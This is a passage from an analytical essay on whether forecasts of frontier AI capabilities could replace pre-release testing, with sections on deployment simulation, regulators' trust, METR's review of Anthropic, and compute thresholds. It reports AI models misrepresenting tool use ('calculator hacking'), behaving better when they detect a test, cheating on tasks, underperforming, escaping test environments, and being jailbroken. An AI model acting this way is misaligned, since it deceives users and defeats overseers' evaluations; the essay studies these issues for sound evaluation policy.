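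With the stakes assumed for models A and B, the developer should release a model if its safeguards fail less than 16% of the time. A forecast of 5% that might be wrong by a factor of ten is too imprecise to settle that decision, because the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. The method also assumes that queries in public use resemble those in the test, but attackers change their approach when it fails.

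*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an OpenAI method that deals with more ordinary use. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior is the forecast for public use, which the researchers check against real conversations after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

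The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the standard tests in 7. This is a small sample, and it leaves out smaller changes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the predicted rates.

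Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.1 had introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic but presented this as a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT. They write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

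Both methods forecast a model's behavior by running that model. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small number of queries to a large number, and Williams and colleagues from old conversations to new ones. Neither group predicts a large model's behavior from smaller models, so a developer that used these methods would still be testing its finished model before release.

One forecast in the OpenAI study assumed that each kind of misbehavior would be as common as it had been with the previous model, so it did not require running the new one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and the researchers found no overall advantage for the simulation in a statistical test they had specified in advance.

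That is the best evidence here for replacing behavior tests with forecasts, since many behaviors seem to change little from one model to the next. But assuming no change is least useful when a model behaves differently from its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The assumption also could not have predicted calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, but an automated search of the simulated conversations would have found it before release.

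Developers might eventually predict behavior from how they train a model. The experiment with the Opus-class model suggests that one warning sign is the number of training tasks a model can pass by cheating. Anthropic found that its best method for reducing deception worked on a model 4.5 times larger, so some effects of training may carry over predictably to larger models. A capability forecast alone cannot satisfy the second condition, but exact forecasts of capabilities and safeguards could if combined with an exact theory of how training affects behavior.

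### Models that recognize tests

Even if a release decision depends on a model's behavior, current tests may not measure that behavior well. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes tests for misalignment as still nascent. These tests have to establish what a model will actually do, which is harder than establishing what it can do. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared several older models and found them quite sensitive to simple changes in the wording of a prompt, so small details can change a test's result.

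A more serious problem is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. For every standard test, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation in about 27% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and in 1.2% of runs on reward-hacking tests. There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "generally behave unusually well" after noticing that a scenario might be a test.

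Good's theorem assumes that a test doesn't change what it measures, and a model that behaves better when tested violates that assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the conversations it thinks are real and in none that it thinks are tests. If it recognizes 99% of test conversations, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of them, and a test with 500 conversations will find no misbehavior about 37% of the time. If it thinks only 5% of the test conversations are tests, as in OpenAI's simulation, it will misbehave in 19% of them, and 500 conversations will almost certainly reveal the problem.

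Anthropic's sandbox results need the same caution. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 21% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better recognition of tests. Anthropic also examines the models' internal workings and records of their use inside the company, so its evidence doesn't come only from staged scenarios.

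A model's recognition that it is being tested mostly weakens good results as evidence of safe behavior. If GPT-6.1 Astra had realized that OpenAI was testing it and improved its behavior, it would have been more prone to deceive than the tests indicated, and OpenAI would have had even more reason to hold it back.

OpenAI's simulation avoids most of the clues that let a model recognize a test, but it misses rare events. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. If a model answered a billion messages a day, behavior at that rate could occur 5,000 times a day. For rare and severe failures, OpenAI still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests, which models can recognize more easily.

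### Does this change the subject?

A defender of forecasting could object that none of this is about dangerous-capability tests. The original question was whether a developer that can predict a model's capabilities should still measure them, and measuring honesty or attacking filters doesn't answer it. Scale AI's *Fortress* makes a similar distinction. It describes the virology questions that OpenAI and Anthropic use as a measure of what a model can do with dangerous knowledge. *Fortress* itself measures how often a model complies with malicious requests, using more than 1,000 expert-written prompts, and pairs each with a harmless request to check whether the model refuses too much.

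The objection is largely correct. GPT-6.1 Astra's deception and the cheap jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 give a developer no reason to measure a virology score it already knows. A developer with an exact capability forecast should drop the virology questions and spend the money on testing its safeguards and the model's behavior. The gaps in the forecast justify some kind of pre-deployment testing but don't by themselves justify dangerous-capability tests.

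Capability and propensity are harder to separate when a capability score depends on how the model behaves during the test. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give up when a task became hard. How hard a model tries is a propensity, but it affects nearly every capability score.

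Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks if it kept trying, but it gives up on a third of the tasks it could finish, so it scores 40%. If the developer trains the next model to persist, the score will rise to 60% without any new ability. A forecaster who had fitted a trend to the earlier models' scores would have underestimated both the next model's score and what a determined user could already get from the earlier models with a better prompt.

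Cheating can instead raise scores. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly need to consider loopholes that let a model score well on a task without solving it as intended. If a developer trains its next model not to cheat, that model's score may fall even as its ability grows. Refusals also lower scores, as they did on GPT-6 Astra's biology tests.

Scaling trends predict measured scores, which can differ from a model's capability, meaning what it can do with proper elicitation. A defender of forecasting can reply that an exact forecast of capability would, by definition, already account for effort, cheating and refusals. But to make such a forecast from scaling trends, someone has to work out how far these distorted each earlier score, and then assume that the next model will not hold back in some new way.

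The assumption that a score reflects a model's ability is safest for short questions, where the model has little opportunity to give up or cheat and testers can count its refusals, and least safe for long tasks with tools, such as breaking into a practice network. Even if a developer predicted the score on such a task exactly, it would still have to read records of the finished model's attempts to learn whether a failure meant that the model lacked the ability or had stopped trying.

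## Verification: outsiders who cannot check the forecast

A developer could know exactly what its next model will be able to do and still fail to convince a regulator, because the forecast depends on the model's compute, training data, algorithms and training methods, and most of that information is private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. When Anthropic credited its human researchers with Mythos Preview's jump above the trend, it acknowledged that its most direct evidence for this was also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

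Developers also have reasons to slant what they disclose. Investors like to hear about fast progress, while a low number is more likely to satisfy a regulator who might demand safeguards. In June 2026, days after filing to go public, Anthropic published figures on how much Claude was speeding up its engineers. Tom's Hardware noted that they were all self-reported and unaudited. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that Anthropic's spending commitments give it a powerful incentive not to pause. The company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel.

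None of this is evidence that Anthropic misreported anything, but a rule for releasing models has to work even for developers that would misreport. A developer might bear only 3 of the 100 units of harm in the earlier release example. If it knows that its model is dangerous, leaving out the safeguards makes it 1 unit better off, while everyone else bears the other 97 units of harm. It would therefore gain by underreporting its compute if that moved the forecast below the danger threshold.

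### The regulator's calculation

In the release example, safeguards cost 4, a dangerous model released without them causes harm of 100, and a test costs 0.5. Suppose scientists have found a formula that perfectly predicts capabilities from inputs. The developer reports its inputs, and the formula puts the model below the threshold.

The regulator thinks there is a 0.95 probability that the inputs are accurate. If they aren't, the formula's answer is useless, and the regulator puts the chance that the model is above the threshold at 0.4. The regulator's *p* is therefore 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 2, which an error-free test would reduce to 0.08, so the test is worth 1.92 before subtracting its cost. An honest developer knows that its inputs are accurate, so its *p* is zero and the test is worth nothing to it.

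| Regulator's confidence in the inputs | Chance that the model is dangerous (*p*) | Value of an error-free test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.004 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 1.92 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 3.84 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 3.68 |

The regulator should skip the test only if it is at least 98.7% confident in the inputs, which is hard to reach when it cannot check them. If its confidence is below 90%, it should require safeguards unless a test shows that they are unnecessary. An honest developer would then want the test too, even though it would learn nothing from the result, because a clean result would spare it safeguards costing 4.

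The figure of 0.4 depends on why the inputs might be wrong. If the likely cause is a clerical error, a mistake is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The chance might then be 0.1, which makes the test worth 0.48, just less than it costs. If the likely cause is a developer trying to get a dangerous model past the regulator, the chance might be 0.8, which makes the test worth 3.84. The case for testing here therefore rests mostly on the possibility of deliberate misreporting.

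### Inputs, training run and released model

Even with a perfect formula, the regulator has to trust that the developer reported the inputs truthfully, that training produced the model those inputs imply, and that the developer will release that same model.

A capability test can't confirm the inputs, because many combinations of compute, data and methods could lead to the same score. The regulator could infer from a score far above the forecast that something was wrong, but not what. To find out, auditors would need the computing cluster's logs, the developer's purchase records, and samples of the training data. However, the regulator may not need to know the cause to make the release decision, because it will have measured the capability directly.

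Training runs can also go wrong without anyone lying. Hardware fails, code has bugs, and a filter meant to remove virology papers from the training data may let some through. The developer would then report its plan truthfully but be mistaken about its model. A test can catch such a fault if it measures the affected capability, so an honest developer has as much reason to test as a regulator does. Logs are more useful for finding the cause. If the test's own questions get into the training data, the score will rise without any gain in ability, so testers need questions that the developer has never seen.

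A test of one model doesn't show that the company will release that model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, raised this problem after its work on GPT-4 in 2023. It wrote that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version, and that it would also need to do its own fine-tuning. To let others check which model was released, the tester can compute a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. An auditor can later compare it with the hash of the model running on the company's servers. Ordinary users can't do this, because they see only the model's answers.

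### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR recently had an unusually close look at the information behind a developer's forecasts. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's research is moving and how much of the speed comes from AI. The assessment doesn't test whether a particular model is safe to release, but METR needed much of what a capability forecaster would need.

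Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the review, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. They also held about 15 staff interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

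METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

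Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. An outsider who fitted a trend to public scores would have got the wrong slope and couldn't have detected the error.

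METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information in exchange for access. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It kept its main conclusions but told readers they would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

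Readers therefore can't judge whether the hidden evidence supports a factor of two more strongly than 1.3 or three. They also have to trust METR's independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all this, along with the concern that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

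METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

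The estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of two, but someone deciding whether the threshold had been crossed would want to know how close and uncertain the estimate was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer can leave outsiders with the wrong impression without stating a false number, and METR could correct the impression here only because Anthropic showed it the private version of the report.

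### Could inspection replace the test?

If auditors could check the developer's inputs, the regulator might be able to rely on the formula and skip the test. Suppose an audit always reveals whether the inputs are accurate. If they are, the regulator allows release without safeguards. If they aren't, it requires safeguards, because a 0.4 chance of danger is far above the 0.04 cutoff. The expected loss is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the audit is worth 1.80, almost as much as the test. A test after the audit would add only 0.12, less than its cost.

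If the audit catches about three quarters of false reports, a clean result leaves the regulator confident enough to skip the capability test. So for a regulator with a perfect formula and good auditors, inspection could replace the test, as long as someone also checks that the run went as planned and that the developer releases the right model. The choice between inspection and testing would then depend on cost. METR's review took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for 11 weeks, and it didn't try to verify every input to a particular model.

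METR's experience is an imperfect guide because METR had no perfect formula for predicting capabilities. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Those difficulties came from the limits of forecast accuracy, and an exact science of scaling would remove them.

Better forecasting wouldn't remove developers' secrecy about their inputs, and might make it worse. If everyone had a formula that predicted capabilities from inputs, competitors could use a list of one company's inputs to reproduce its results. Better forecasts would therefore give developers more reason to hide their inputs. A test score reveals much less. A competitor that learns GPT-6 Astra's virology score knows what is possible but not how OpenAI achieved it.

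Some of METR's other work fits this pattern. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, writing for the group, listed the redactions: details of OpenAI's answers to a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR says the report notes any redactions that mattered to its conclusions. These reviews covered different questions from the Anthropic review, so the comparison is only suggestive.

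Testers need some inside information too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to the GPT-5 checklist increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. A tester who knew nothing about how OpenAI had trained GPT-5 would have had less reason to believe the model's scores.

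Testing can also support a conclusion when a developer's own argument for it is weak. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of METR's own tests. Among other objections, METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

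Developers could disclose much more about their forecasts than Anthropic did. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. Under it, roughly, anyone could see the training code, scaling curves and model designs that any AI researcher can see, and run the experiments that any researcher can run. Outsiders could then make the forecast themselves. They could also fine-tune and test the models, so even under this proposal they wouldn't have to rely on the forecast alone.

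### Tests that developers run themselves

Developers do most testing themselves, so a regulator that doesn't trust the inputs a developer reports has little reason to trust its test results. A company willing to understate its compute could also understate a score, use weak elicitation or test a different model from the one it releases.

An in-house test still catches honest mistakes. Suppose half of all false inputs are mistakes and half are lies, and the model has the same 0.4 chance of being dangerous either way. An honest developer that finds its model dangerous will say so, while a dishonest one will report that its model is safe whatever it finds. An in-house test is then worth 0.96 to the regulator, half as much as an outside test, and it would be worth nothing if all false inputs were lies.

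The objection is therefore right about most current testing. The argument from distrust supports tests that someone else runs or at least watches, but it gives a developer no reason to privately repeat a measurement it can already predict. Some testing is done by outsiders. METR's *Updates* summarize its pre-deployment evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

But an outside tester isn't necessarily independent. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what they could publish. Under Anthropic's new arrangement, six METR employees have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their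 findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, has less access and needs approval to publish. Mother Jones contrasts these arrangements with the much stricter independence of bank examiners.

A tester's independence can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a tester gives one developer in 20 a clean report regardless of what the developer's model can do. The test is still worth 1.82 to the regulator in the example if those developers are a random selection, but it is worth nothing if they are exactly the developers that misreport their inputs, perhaps because they looked for a compliant tester.

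### Results that nobody else can repeat

Someone who reads about a test but can't run it has to trust the tester, as readers of METR's redacted report do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. But Cotra thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. This would also help people tell good evaluators from ones that are too friendly to the companies. METR's review of Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of that standard.

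For the release decision, only the regulator or a tester it has chosen needs to be able to repeat the test. A second tester with access to the model can repeat a capability test in days or weeks, whereas checking a forecast by repeating the training run would mean building another frontier model. Once a model is public, many more people can test it, although safeguards will block some of the questions that matter most.

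Secrecy also makes tests hard to check. Testers have reason to keep their questions secret, because developers can train on published ones and some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. But readers then can't judge whether the questions were any good. Several groups can get around this by each writing their own secret questions on the same subject and testing the same model. If groups that don't depend on the developer get similar results, a reader has good reason to believe them without seeing the questions.

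## What tests do in law and company policy besides informing the release decision

If a developer had an exact forecast of its model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards, and the regulator believed it, testing the finished model would tell neither of them anything new about whether to release it. The test might still be worth running, because laws and company policies use tests for at least four other purposes: triggering a duty, choosing safeguards, creating a record for later disputes and giving a government notice. Each of these is a reason to test only if a trusted forecast could not serve the same purpose.

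### Four other uses

A test result can trigger a legal duty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for US legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one of them would let the government block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up. Companies already bind themselves in a similar way. For example, OpenAI applied its High-level protections in biology because of GPT-6 Astra's test results.

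Tests also help developers design safeguards, because they produce answers that engineers can read as well as a score. Suppose a developer accurately forecasts that its model will answer 58% of a set of virology questions correctly. The developer then knows that it needs filters, but not what they should catch. If its engineers run the test and read the answers, they might find that the model gives its most dangerous help in response to photographs of failed experiments, which a text-only filter would miss.

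Test records can matter years later in court. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety law, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. Whether a company took reasonable care depends partly on what it knew or should have known before release. A dated test result is evidence of that and can help either side. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, makes part of this record public by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

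Early notice of a model's capabilities can be useful even to a government that has no power to stop its release. An agency that learns a month before release that a model is good at breaking into software can warn hospitals and banks, whatever the developer decides. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

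### Forecast first, then test: the EU's AI Act

The EU uses a forecast of capability to decide which models need a test. Its 2024 AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Because regulators can't test every model, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, so notice can be due before training ends.

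This presumption is a crude legal forecast of capability, and it can be wrong in either direction. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risks even if it used less compute. If the classification stands, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

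The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary compliance guide published in 2025, also uses forecasts to help companies prepare safeguards in time. Companies that sign its safety chapter estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They must still evaluate the model when it arrives.

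The Code relaxes some requirements, such as the use of outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the company must have no reason to expect materially different risks, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A company therefore has to run some cheap tests to be exempt from expensive ones. The Code as written would require those cheap tests even if the company could predict the scores exactly.

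The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. It sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. In some of the requests, the AI Office asked about outside evaluations and about how companies monitor models after release. If the information a company supplies is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

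In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January, partly into whether the companies had adequately assessed the risks from their models' capabilities. The Commission has not yet imposed a fine, which can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

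### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic has also used estimates to schedule tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have one. Anthropic defined this as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure, based on scaling trends, that combines training compute with algorithmic improvements. Doubling both the training compute and the efficiency of the training method would count as a fourfold increase.

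Anthropic used automated tests in areas relevant to the risks to estimate the gain. If the gain was smaller than fourfold, it could skip the slower work, such as trials with human experts. But it also required a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated, even if nobody had trained a larger model.

The policy makes sense because a quick estimate can show that a more demanding test is unlikely to change the decision, and the time limit covers improvements that the estimate would miss. In each full assessment, Anthropic also informally forecast how much the results might rise with further training and elicitation before the next assessment.

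### Compute and loss as substitutes for capability

A rule that relies on a forecast depends on the accuracy of the measurement behind it. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each company would commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

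The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The last column of this table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have restricted GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which equals about 19 months of progress at Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

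Kaplan also warns that developers would find ways around a limit on loss. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. A measure that is useful for forecasting can therefore work poorly as a legal trigger, because developers change how they train to avoid it. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability benchmarks run after all training is complete and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

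Training compute has a similar weakness. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that were the most capable of their time. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that its totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

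Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. A capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ about 27 months later. Regulators could keep up with this change alone by lowering the threshold on a schedule. But writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that the amount of capability gained also depends on the kind of compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. The writers estimate that the reasoning training behind this gain probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

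In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, and rules based on training compute usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Compute counts also leave out any capabilities that tools add after training.

### Why a bad predictor can be a good filter

Compute thresholds can be useful without predicting capability closely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 for using them only to choose which models to test, and basing any restrictions on the test results. Without a filter like this, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands of startup models that could hardly be dangerous. Compute is a practical filter because developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can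 check the figure afterwards, and it is largely comparable across companies.

In the earlier worked example, a test that costs 0.5 is worth running only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.52%. Testing 1,000 small models that each have a 0.01% chance of being dangerous would cost 500 and avoid an expected loss of only 9.6. But testing ten efficient models below the regulatory threshold that each have a 3% chance would cost 5 and avoid an expected loss of 28.8. A regulator can therefore tolerate a threshold that requires tests of many harmless models, since each mistake adds only the cost of one test, but should move the threshold when dangerous models begin to fall below it.

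IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models, which still exempts startups. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, so the lower threshold would only be a first filter.

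### When engineers can skip the test

Aircraft certification has a longer history of rules on when a prediction can replace a test. US rule 14 CFR 25.307 requires the maker of a large airplane to show that its structure is strong enough for each critical loading condition. The maker can use structural analysis only for the kind of structure where "experience has shown this method to be reliable", according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure*. Otherwise it must run tests. The basic intent of this requirement has not changed since the early 1940s, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Proof of Structure* (2014).

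The structure must withstand the limit load, the highest load the makers expect in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also withstand the ultimate load, normally 1.5 times as high, without failing. The FAA considers proof by testing alone impractical in most cases, so much of the evidence comes from analysis. The more a design differs from ones already tested, the more new testing the maker needs to do. The last column below lists AI models that may be comparable.

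| Type of structure | Evidence the FAA typically expects | Comparable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| New: significantly different design or materials | Analysis and new strength tests | The first model trained by a new method, as o1 was |
| Similar new: comparable to a tested design | Analysis, earlier tests and limited new tests | A somewhat larger model trained by a familiar method |
| Derivative: nearly identical to a tested design | Analysis and earlier tests | A minor update to a tested model, with the same tools |

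The maker has to justify any claim that its structure belongs in one of the two less demanding categories. For example, if an airplane becomes heavier and its maker thickens some parts to match, without changing the materials or general layout, the earlier tests may be enough. Changing the spacing of the ribs inside a wing may require new tests. The FAA also considers how serious a failure would be. If a test result differs from the analysis, the maker should find out why, even if the structure passed.

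An equivalent rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer that wants to skip a test. The developer would need a record of accurately forecasting results on the dangerous-capability tests, for models trained in similar ways and equipped with similar tools. Evidence that some capabilities improve smoothly under the right metric would not be enough. The developer would also have to show that the usual forecast error was small compared with the gap between the predicted score and the danger threshold.

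Claude Opus 4.7 might have qualified, because it was close to Anthropic's trend and less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which the company had already tested. Mythos Preview would not have qualified, because it was larger and more capable than any model in the record. The first model to approach a danger threshold would nearly always need a test, since no earlier model would have shown that forecasts were reliable at that level.

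The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is in one respect. Structural analysis draws on mechanics and measured properties of materials, which help engineers recognize when a design change takes them outside the method's range. An AI forecaster usually has only a fitted curve and may not know which change in training will make it inaccurate. OpenAI and Anthropic could see that reasoning training was new, but most changes are less obvious.

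A long enough record of exact forecasts would still satisfy the rule, so aviation is a precedent for dropping tests as well as for requiring them. But the helicopter rule, in eCFR's *Proof of structure*, accepts reliable analysis and still always requires certain tests, such as endurance tests of the rotors and drop tests of the landing gear. Lawmakers could likewise require a few tests of every frontier model, but they would need a reason to think that forecasts of those results were less trustworthy than others or that mistakes about them were especially harmful.

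### The price of mandatory tests

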